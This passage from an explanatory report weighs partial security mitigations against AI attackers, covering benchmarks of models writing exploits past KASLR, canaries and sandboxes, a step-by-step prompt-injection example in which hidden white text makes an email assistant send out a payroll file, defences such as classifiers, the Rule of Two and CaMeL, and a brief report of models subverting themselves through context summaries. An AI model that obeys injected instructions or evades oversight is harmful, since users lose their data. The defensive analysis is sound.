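KASLR is hard to place in either category. It hides the layout of kernel memory, and an attacker who can write to that memory needs the layout to know what he is overwriting. KASLR therefore fits the definition of a hard barrier, but a leaked address reveals the layout. Carlini and colleagues use KASLR to illustrate why the model had to combine flaws, one to reveal the layout and another to do the damage. They also report a leak that needed no memory error, because the kernel disclosed one of its own addresses by design.

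So the same mitigation blocks an attacker who has one flaw but only slows an attacker who can find a second. How much it slows him depends on how common suitable flaws are in the code he can reach and how easily he can search for them. An AI model makes the search easier, so over the long run KASLR might weaken in much the same way as mitigations that only slow an attack.

W^X is a better example of a hard barrier, because it enforces a rule and doesn't rely on a secret that could leak. But it only stops attackers from running their own data as code, so it doesn't block those who can reach the same goal another way. Whether a mitigation is a hard barrier therefore depends on the attack and the attacker, and one that blocks a simple overflow may not block a more elaborate attack.

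This reading could also explain the contrast in the Linux results. A remote attacker reaches only the parts of the kernel that handle network traffic, whereas a program on the machine can call on much more of it, so a local attacker has far more places to look for the second flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they did not run the remote attacks with the defences switched off. Some of the remote flaws might have been impractical to exploit even without defences.

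If the attacker can find and test each flaw separately, the layers add to his work rather than multiply it, as with Lohn's attacker who learns which layer stopped him. The chances that each flaw he needs exists in code he can reach do multiply. Fixing flaws makes it less likely that he has all of them, so repairs strengthen KASLR even when they remove a flaw that would be harmless alone.

### Rerunning exploits with the mitigations on

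*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct test. It collects 898 real flaws, of which 520 are from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. An AI agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a secret, which it can read only by running code without authorisation. A second AI system checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

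The main runs had standard mitigations switched off. The researchers then turned the mitigations on and reran every task a model had solved. The mitigations were canaries and address randomisation for ordinary programs, and address randomisation and the inner sandbox for V8. For the kernel, they were KASLR and a restriction on a feature that lets ordinary programs reach more of the kernel's code. The table gives the number of successful exploits before and after.

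| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four other models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The four other models were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

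The mitigations helped against every model. They stopped 112 of Mythos Preview's exploits, more than any other model's, because it had more exploits to stop. But the share that still worked rose with the strength of the attacker. Someone who had tested only against the four weakest models would have measured 100% coverage and might have mistaken the mitigations for hard barriers. The share that got through tripled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, whose tested versions are dated seven weeks apart.

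An attacker's strength also depends on the target. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits, while GPT-5.5 kept only 3 of 27. GPT-5.5 did better in the kernel, with 8 exploits to Mythos Preview's 3, although these counts are small. Different models also solved different tasks, so a defender facing both models is exposed to more exploits than either would produce alone.

The rerun has several limits, which do not all push in the same direction:

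- Some of the drop is chance, like the variation between Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attacks. In a related benchmark, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the flaws it could exploit. If that held here, a rerun without any mitigations would have produced about 105 successes instead of 157, and the mitigations would explain only the fall from 105 to 45.
- The researchers did not rerun tasks that a model had failed the first time. Some of those might have worked on a second attempt even with the defences on, so 45 is probably too low as an estimate of what Mythos Preview could do on all 898 flaws.
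- The mitigations went on together, so the totals don't show the marginal coverage of a canary once address randomisation is in place.
- The original runs ended after two hours. If the reruns did too, they count a layer that the model could have beaten in five hours as one that stopped it.

The time limit matters most here because it prevents the experiment from distinguishing mitigations that block an attack from those that only slow it. Wang and colleagues did let two models work on the main tasks for up to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 found almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear plateau. More time would probably have helped it against the defended versions too, but how much is unknown.

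### A sandbox against successive models

Another benchmark, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), leaves the mitigations on throughout, keeping the ordinary release settings, including the inner sandbox, address randomisation and canaries. Lee and Brumley gave nine models the source code for 41 known flaws in V8, along with the patch that fixes each one. They checked 16 separate abilities on the way from triggering the flaw to running code, rather than recording only success or failure. Each model had three runs per flaw, each lasting up to 300 rounds of thinking and acting.

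The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the five strongest models reached each stage.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Reached beyond the sandbox | Ran their own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

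GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when the researchers let it use OpenAI's own coding tool.

The eight models open to the public at the time gained control inside the sandbox in 54 combinations of model and flaw, and got beyond it in two. The sandbox therefore let through about 4% of the attacks that reached it. For Mythos Preview, it let through 21 of 35, or 60%. Running code in V8 gives an attacker control of one browser tab, and to complete the attack they must still get past the browser's outer sandbox.

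Lee and Brumley's cost figures give a rough idea of the work factor. Runs with Mythos Preview cost $204 each on average, so the 123 runs cost about $25,000 in total, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 in use. That reward is a rough guide to what this kind of work has been worth, though it is not the same as the cost of the labour.

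Later models did better still. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same 41 flaws and counted full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the company's new model a score of 100%, meaning that it ran code in at least one of five attempts at every task. OpenAI warns that this score may be too high because the model had probably seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore also built a version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. On that version, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code much more often than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

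These scores count complete exploits, so they can't give a miss rate for the sandbox alone. Still, in May a publicly available model that gained control inside the sandbox almost never escaped it, while by September the strongest one on general release usually did.

Comparing different tests of the same model gives only weak evidence of how much mitigations help. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98%) on the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser, in a test without the browser's process sandbox and some other layers, compared with 54% on ExploitBench. But the Firefox test used a different engine and different flaws, and the model could look through the available crashes for one that was easy to develop into an exploit.

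### What extra hours are worth

OpenAI's own specialists also tested GPT-6 Astra on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, giving it a goal and the source code but no advice. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on the browser that escaped its sandbox. The specialists then found that this build lacked some of the mitigations in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt the attack to that release, which took 12 more hours. On the kernel, in a hardened configuration, the model took less than 12 hours to find a new flaw and use it to raise a local user's privileges.

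The 12 extra hours on the browser are one of the few direct measurements of how much mitigations slow an AI attacker. They are a rough upper limit on the delay in this one case, because ordinary differences between the two versions must have accounted for part of the time. The extra work could take a human expert weeks, whereas up to 64 copies of a model can do it overnight. If the missing mitigations had included a barrier that the model could not get past, it would not have finished.

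The security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target when it tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges with real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the seven in the top category. The finding on hardened targets looks inconsistent with OpenAI's own results, but the two companies may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI withholds the names and settings of its targets to protect users, so outsiders cannot compare them with Irregular's.

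The value of a delay depends on what the defender can do with it. When staff reported the Dridex emails, the company used the time to clean the infected device. Slowing down an attacker who is writing an exploit gives no warning, because he works on his own copy of the software, where the defender can't see him. The delay mainly helps by giving users time to install patches. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, the time attackers need to write an exploit is then what protects users who have not installed it. If that time falls from weeks to hours, mitigations that only slow exploit writing stop protecting anyone who updates once a month.

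Friction later in an attack can still help the defender. An intruder who has to search a network, try several accounts and move from machine to machine does so on the defender's equipment, where monitoring can catch him. Friction can slow the attack, which gives the monitors more time, and make it noisier, which gives them more to notice. A cheap and patient AI agent reduces the first benefit but not necessarily the second.

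Defenders can also use AI to repair flaws faster, which strengthens barriers like KASLR by leaving attackers fewer flaws to combine. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. But a patch protects only the machines that install it, and software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April.

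### Evidence from attacks outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests show what attackers could do, but not what they do in practice. A 2014 study looked for evidence of real attacks in data that security products had collected from users' computers. Its main measure was the *exploitation ratio*, the share of a software product's publicly known flaws that attackers used in real attacks. Tudor Dumitraș, who co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*. He reports that attackers used only about 15% of known flaws overall, and that no product in the study had a ratio above 35%.

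The ratio fell notably after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and again after that of Adobe Reader 10, a PDF reader. Both releases introduced a sandbox. Newly installed copies also went longer before anyone tried to exploit them. These results are consistent with the sandboxes making attacks difficult enough that many flaws were not worth exploiting.

The evidence for the sandboxes themselves is weaker than it looks. Internet Explorer 7 also dropped several old components, which reduced the code an attacker could reach, and Dumitraș says it is difficult to isolate the effect of one mechanism when a product has several. The browser's sandbox worked only on Windows Vista, so users who installed version 7 on the older Windows XP got the other changes without it. The ratio also covers one product at a time, so it would still have fallen if criminals had moved to another program on the same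 computers, as counterfeit card fraud did when thieves moved online.

Some evidence suggests that exploit prices were rising. In 2013 the maker of Blackhole, a kit that criminals rented to attack visitors to websites, advertised a $100,000 budget for buying exploits of flaws still unknown to software makers. Dumitraș calls this anecdotal. Successful friction should raise prices, and the increase would matter most to Herley's profit-seeking criminals.

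The best field evidence so far on attacks that use AI is from the NCSC. Early in November 2026, officials said that makers were discovering many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, which it linked to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities a typical attacker had lacked, but that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed.

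The two statements are compatible, because the number of attacks that use AI can rise while attackers ignore most newly discovered flaws. The November report also supports the view that mitigations which work by making attacks tedious are losing value, since attackers are doing familiar things faster and more cheaply. But it does not show that criminals are now defeating canaries or sandboxes. It concerns organisations that had left known weaknesses open, and an attacker who can get in through an unpatched server has no reason to try to defeat those protections.

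In early December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test of the UK's AI Security Institute, which contains no planted flaw. The NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. Taking a system off the internet blocks remote attackers, whether human or machine, for as long as it stays disconnected.

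## Prompt injection and the dispute over filters that catch most attacks

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model will read, so that the model carries them out. It is a useful test of the argument for partial mitigations because nobody has a complete fix, at least one developer publishes detailed failure rates, and specialists disagree about the value of a filter that catches 99% of attacks.

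### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model continues a single sequence of text. When a company builds an assistant around a model, the assistant's software combines the company's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's request and any documents the task needs into that sequence. If a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Training makes this less likely, but no rule in the software prevents it.

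Suppose the clerk's company gives her an email assistant that can read her inbox, open the shared folders and send messages in her name. The attack takes five steps:

1. An attacker emails her an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, which asks for the payroll file to go to an outside address.
2. The clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
3. The software puts her request and the full text of every email, including the white line, into one prompt.
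4. The model writes the summary and also issues a command to send the payroll file.
5. The software sends it, because the assistant has permission to open the file and to send mail.

The clerk didn't click anything or type a password, so a phone code or passkey would not have helped. The attacker doesn't need to know who she is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 explains that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and attack every assistant that summarises it.

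People often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the NCSC in December 2025, David C warns that the comparison is misleading because current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. A *security boundary* is a separation that a system's maker promises to uphold. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he concluded that nobody may ever fully mitigate the problem and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* adds his advice to treat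 models as "confusable deputies", meaning helpers that a stranger can trick into misusing their powers.

Hidden instructions can arrive by less obvious routes than email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attacker planting them in a database, through which they pass from one AI agent to another. They may even come from the agent itself. When an agent runs out of room for text, it writes itself a summary and continues from that. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI caught some of its models in training using these summaries to subvert themselves.

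### Lowering the odds or limiting the damage

Defenders can make the model less likely to follow the white line, or they can limit what happens if it does.

| Measure | Effect on the payroll attack | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore instructions in documents | The model usually just summarises the invoice | Wording that the training did not prepare it for |
| A classifier that checks incoming text | The software removes or flags the email | An instruction that reads like ordinary business |
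| Warnings in the prompt, or marks around outside text | The model has a clearer sign that the line is not the clerk's | Text that the model follows anyway |
| Withheld permissions | The assistant cannot open the payroll folder | Misuse of whatever it can still open |
| Separated data flows | The white line never reaches the model that chooses actions | A false summary |
| Human approval | The clerk sees the outgoing message and can refuse | A clerk who approves without reading |

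Training, classifiers and warnings lower the share of attacks that succeed. Ordinary software enforces permissions and separated flows, so they work even if the email completely deceives the model. Approval by the clerk does not depend on the model either, but she will probably stop reading the requests if she gets forty a day.

The large developers publish defences that mix these measures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's as hardened system prompts, spotlighting (which isolates outside text), and a detector called Prompt Shields. Microsoft also developed FIDES, which tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules about where it may go. In June 2025 Google's security team described five layers for its Gemini assistant: classifiers, reminders to stick to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, a confirmation step before risky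 actions, and notices to users about attacks it had stopped.

The software developer Simon Willison's (2025) biggest complaint about the launch of OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025 was that the company said little about prompt injection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, then listed its defences: training, overlapping guardrails, detection systems and a mode in which the agent browses without the user's logins. He called the problem unsolved. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that nobody may ever solve it completely, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

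Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in its coding tool, has two layers. Probes inspect incoming text for what look like injected instructions, and a second classifier blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. The layers do examine different evidence, an approach that reduced overlap in the tests of spam filters and antivirus products. But a hidden request that resembles routine work might pass both, and measuring how often requires testing the two together.

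### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distrusts companies that sell filters for it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he writes that they tend to claim to catch 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". He has said the same of 99%. A website that let through one SQL injection in a hundred would be unacceptable, because an attacker could keep trying until one worked.

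If attempts were independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, but real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a late-2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares those results with the rates predicted from the single-attempt rate, assuming independence.

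| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so many of the later attempts go into cases that were never going to work. Still, a filter that stops 95% of single attempts but fails against a patient attacker 63% of the time fits Willison's description. Published defences have done worse against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) found that such attackers got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time.

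### The 2026 figures

Models improved a good deal in the following year. Gray Swan's current benchmark grew out of a public competition to hijack AI agents, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from the competition, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios where a successful attack would steal data, delete files or make an unwanted payment. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, whose successor came out in November, gives the chance of at least one success in up to 15 attempts.

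| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic ran its models without their prompt injection safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had theirs. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competition, because attackers had tailored their attempts to those models.

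Prompt injection succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 5 of 7,124 runs. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. The true chance for these particular attacks is probably lower, since the curve for Opus 4.5 flattened.

These are fixed attacks, though, and the results change when the attacks do. In July The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Two months later Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions by then, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

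For a harder test, Gray Swan trains an automated attacker on the same scenarios it will attack and gives it 200 attempts at each. The table shows Fable 5.1's results. The browser row comes from a separate Anthropic test with ten attempts per scenario. The safeguards in that row are the full auto mode, while the other rows add only the probes.

| Test | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without → with safeguards |
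|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

In both coding tests the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded. They completely protected 13 scenarios against the earlier attacker and two against the stronger one. Judged by the share of attempts stopped, the probes look like a good layer in both tests, but in the test with the stronger attacker they would have made little difference to someone with 200 tries at a particular target.

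The stronger attacker had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Without any probes, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted 99.7% of the earlier attacker's attempts but only about 81% of the new one's. Claude Opus 5's resistance fell from 97% to 9%. A model can therefore score above 99% simply because the attacker is still weak. Anthropic considers both attackers unrealistically strong, because a real attacker does not know the target's setup and risks discovery with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for the clerk's inbox, but less so for a widely used coding tool, which an attacker can install and practise on in private.

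The zero for browsing is encouraging, but it covers only attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. Anthropic also reports no separate figures for the two halves of auto mode, so the action classifier's marginal coverage is unknown.

One of Anthropic's own layers adds protection against one kind of attack but plainly exposed users to another. A separate classifier, which guards against misuse of the model for hacking, passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier may have sent the more dangerous requests to the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

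Later in September the company released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, though it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The optimists also have some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included a short list of things it must never do because of an email. But VentureBeat reports that when an attacker targeted the same model through a desktop screen, 17.8% of single attempts worked without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards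 and 57.1% with them. The volunteers had little at stake and were probably less skilled than a trained attacker, and email may be easier to defend than a desktop.

Willison's grade is right for a company deciding whether a filter alone makes it safe to give one assistant access to both outside email and the payroll folder. A determined attacker can keep trying, and the first success exposes everything in the folder. But a provider with millions of users mostly faces the profit-seeking criminals of Herley's model, so a filter that cuts successful attacks by three-quarters prevents real harm.

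The comparison with web security is also imperfect. A filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks counts as a failure there because a complete fix is available, and language models have no such fix. Willison answers that developers can avoid the problem by not giving an agent a dangerous combination of powers. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a complete fix is available, which is the first premise of the argument for partial mitigations, and how much usefulness people would give up to get one.

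### The Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak the data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, turns this into a design rule. Willison (2025) explains in *New prompt injection papers* that it also borrows from a Google Chrome team rule that code should not combine untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language such as C++, and high privileges.

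Under Meta's rule an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

The clerk's assistant has all three. Removing its access to the payroll folder would reduce the possible loss but wouldn't satisfy the rule, because her inbox is also private. Restricting the assistant to mail from colleagues would remove most untrusted text, but colleagues forward outside messages and attackers take over colleagues' accounts. The most practical choice is to let the assistant draft messages and have the clerk send them. The instructions in the white line could then no longer make the assistant email the file out, however they were worded. This is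 a hard barrier only if the software also blocks every other way for data to leave. For example, the assistant can leak data by loading a picture from a web address, because the address can contain the data.

Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked an agent with no private data as safe even if it read untrusted text and could change things. Such an agent can still do harm, for instance by deleting records. Mick Ayzenberg, the Meta researcher who had publicised the rule, answered that any system that matters counts as sensitive. Under that definition the agent would no longer be marked safe, but the rule becomes much stricter, since few useful agents act only on things that don't matter.

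### CaMeL

The Rule of Two removes powers from an agent altogether. Willison also points to a paper on design patterns for AI agents, which instead recommends that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with consequences. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025, is one way to do this. It builds on Willison's earlier *dual LLM pattern*, which uses two models so that the one with powers never reads untrusted text.

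Suppose the clerk asks her assistant to send the finance manager the invoice that a supplier emailed today.

1. A planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program: find the supplier's email, pick out the invoice, look up the manager's address in the company directory, send the invoice there.
2. A second model reads the email and picks out the invoice. It has no tools, so it cannot send or open anything else.
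3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each action the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the company has written. If a rule forbids the action, it refuses or asks the clerk.

The white line cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The labels matter when untrusted text supplies part of an action. If the clerk had asked the assistant to send the invoice to the address given in the email, the attacker could have chosen the address. The address would be labelled as coming from an outside email, so the interpreter could stop for approval.

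This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so new wording does not weaken it. It holds only if the interpreter works correctly, the rules are right and the clerk's own request is trustworthy. CaMeL protects only actions and the movement of data, so the second model could still follow an instruction to write a false summary.

Google DeepMind's researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark of agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this drop as comparatively modest and CaMeL as much more secure than spotlighting, filtering the list of tools, or *prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

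The benchmark probably understates how much the defence limits open-ended work. If the clerk asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier's email requests, the planning model cannot write the plan, because it would have to read the email first. An agent that chooses its next step from what it finds on websites has the same problem. Somebody also has to write and update the rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python for the plans, because its flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data can go, and recommends a simpler language built for security. Willison notes that neither CaMeL nor the design patterns help end users, who connect an assistant to whatever tools they like.

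### Filters on top of design limits

Once CaMeL's interpreter blocks emails that would send the payroll file to an outside address, even a filter that catches 99% of them may add almost no marginal coverage. The filter would help only if the interpreter had a bug or someone had written a rule badly.

A filter can be worth much more against the attacks that CaMeL lets through than against those it blocks. An email could make the second model falsely state in its summary that the supplier has changed its bank details. The interpreter would have no forbidden action to block, and the clerk would read the summary and pay the attacker. A classifier that catches the hidden instruction would prevent this, and so would a phone call to the supplier. Attackers might well turn to false summaries as CaMeL-like designs spread, much as card thieves moved online after payment cards got chips.

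Filters also help when CaMeL's assumption that the user's request is trustworthy fails. The clerk might paste in a prompt that an attacker put on a website, and the planning model would then read the attacker's words directly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore proposes screening the initial request as well, and checking outputs for leaked instructions. It presents CaMeL as a complement to existing defences such as sandboxing. A sandbox that allows an agent to send email will let through messages that carry stolen data, whereas CaMeL checks where each message's contents came from.

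A filter in front of CaMeL could also reduce how many approvals the clerk has to consider, by stopping some of the bad emails that would trigger them. That benefit disappears if the filter stops many genuine invoices, which she would then have to find and release.

Meta has published both kinds of defence. According to VentureBeat, two of its filters together cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. That figure measures what the filters add to an agent without design limits like CaMeL's. To learn what they would add to the clerk's assistant after such a redesign, her company would have to test them on the false summaries and pasted prompts that the design would still allow.

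## The objection that partial mitigations give false assurance

A company that puts a filter in front of the clerk's email assistant may decide that the assistant can now safely open the payroll folder. The filter would stop most hidden instructions, but the ones it missed would do far more damage. This is *false assurance*, or more confidence in a defence than it warrants. Some critics conclude from cases like this that a weak defence can be worse than none.

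The objection contains three claims:

- People believe that a measure does more than it does.
- They take more risks because of it.
- Organisations put off the real repair because of it.

A programmer may overrate a mitigation without taking more risks or postponing repairs, and these three effects need different evidence. A survey can reveal that programmers overrate a mitigation. To show that it leads them to take more risks, researchers have to compare people with and without it. To show that it delays repairs, they have to find a repair that would otherwise have come sooner.

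### The missing canary in FreeBSD

CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited over the network in 2026, was 17 years old. The flaw was in the code that shares files with other computers, which copied part of each incoming message into a 96-byte buffer but accepted up to 400 bytes. The extra bytes could overwrite the return address.

Stack canaries are meant to catch this kind of overflow, and FreeBSD's developers build its kernel with canaries switched on. But Carlini and colleagues explain that the setting FreeBSD used adds canaries only to routines that contain arrays of characters. The programmers had declared this buffer as an array of integers, so the compiler gave the routine no canary, even though the buffer held the same bytes and could overflow in the same way. A stricter version of the setting covers other arrays too. Because canaries were switched on, an engineer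 reading the code could reasonably have concluded that an attack would only crash the machine.

FreeBSD also did not randomise its kernel's address, so an attacker did not need a second flaw to locate the code. Two layers that normally hinder this attack were therefore missing, for unrelated reasons.

Carlini and colleagues write that they might at first have judged the flaw unexploitable because of canaries, and that they learned otherwise only by trying to exploit it. The mistake is easy to make because canaries do catch overflows of this kind, and FreeBSD did use them. The error is to assume that every routine that needs a canary has one, which "the kernel has canaries" seems to imply.

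The case shows how a competent reader could overrate a mitigation, but not that anyone at FreeBSD did. Nobody seems to have known about the flaw during those 17 years, so nobody had dismissed it. The exposure was also limited, since according to FreeBSD's advisory an attacker could take over the kernel only if a particular module was loaded and the attacker could reach the file-sharing server. The maintainers still rated the flaw high in severity, according to Anthropic's record of the finding, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*.

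Ordinary users make a similar mistake about HTTPS, which stops outsiders from reading the traffic between a browser and a website but can also be used by a criminal's site. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) sent test phishing emails to 266 users. They found that 72% of users sent an HTTPS link clicked it, compared with 60% of those sent a link without HTTPS. If the researchers split the users evenly, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 percentage points. Earlier studies had found that users often assume such protocols give protections that they do not. That would explain the extra clicks, although clicks do not show what a person believed.

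### Whether protection makes people careless

The idea that people respond to protection by taking more risks is called *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman proposed it in the 1970s, after seat-belt laws had reduced road deaths less than people expected. The psychologist Gerald Wilde later defended a stronger version, *risk homeostasis*. In his view, everyone has a level of risk they are comfortable with and adjusts their behaviour to return to it. Taken literally, this means that safety measures do not change how much danger people are in.

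*Risk Homeostasis in Information Security* (Renaud and Warkentin, 2017) describes a bitter dispute over both versions. One study found that drivers wearing seat belts followed other cars more closely, while two others found no increase in risky driving. In another experiment, people drove faster with a belt if they had just driven without one, but a comparison between separate groups found no difference, so people may react more to a change in protection than to the protection itself.

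*Using Fingerprint Authentication to Reduce System Security* (Wimberly and Liebrock, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on computer users. The researchers recruited 96 volunteers, mostly students, and analysed data from 94. Each volunteer created two accounts, one with only a password and one with a password and a fingerprint reader. The researchers said they would put $5 into the accounts, hackers would attack the accounts, and volunteers could keep whatever the hackers failed to take.

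The hackers did not exist, and the fingerprint check was fake. After each swipe, the screen showed one of the researchers' fingerprints, and the volunteers who were asked had believed it was their own. The researchers then estimated how many guesses it would take to crack each password, partly by running standard cracking software for about a day.

| | Password only | Password and fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
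| Passwords cracked in the test | 16.8% | 28.4% |
| Volunteers who thought hackers unlikely to beat the account's security | 58.5% | 65.9% |
| Average share of the $5 that volunteers put in | $1.76 | $3.24 |

On average, the passwords on the fingerprint accounts were about 3,000 times easier to guess, though the true factor could be anywhere from 170 to 52,000. Volunteers who put more of their money into the fingerprint account tended to choose a weaker password for it, which suggests that trust in the fingerprint reader was part of the cause.

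The design probably exaggerates the effect because the volunteers had to invent two different passwords, and someone with one strong idea and one weak one would sensibly use the strong one where nothing else protected the money. Wimberly and Liebrock also compared only the first account that each person created. The fingerprint accounts again had weaker passwords, but this comparison showed only that they were at least about ten times easier to guess. Nearly all the passwords were still stronger than the minimum that other researchers recommend for websites.

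A weaker password does not necessarily make the account less safe, because an attacker also has to get past the fingerprint reader. Suppose an attacker can crack the same passwords as the researchers did. The fingerprint account is then easier to break into only if the reader lets through more than 59% of the attackers who have the password (16.8 divided by 28.4). A working reader should let through far fewer. But if attackers can avoid the reader, for instance through an old mail server that accepts the password alone, it stops none of them, and the company would have been better off without it.

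### Antivirus users

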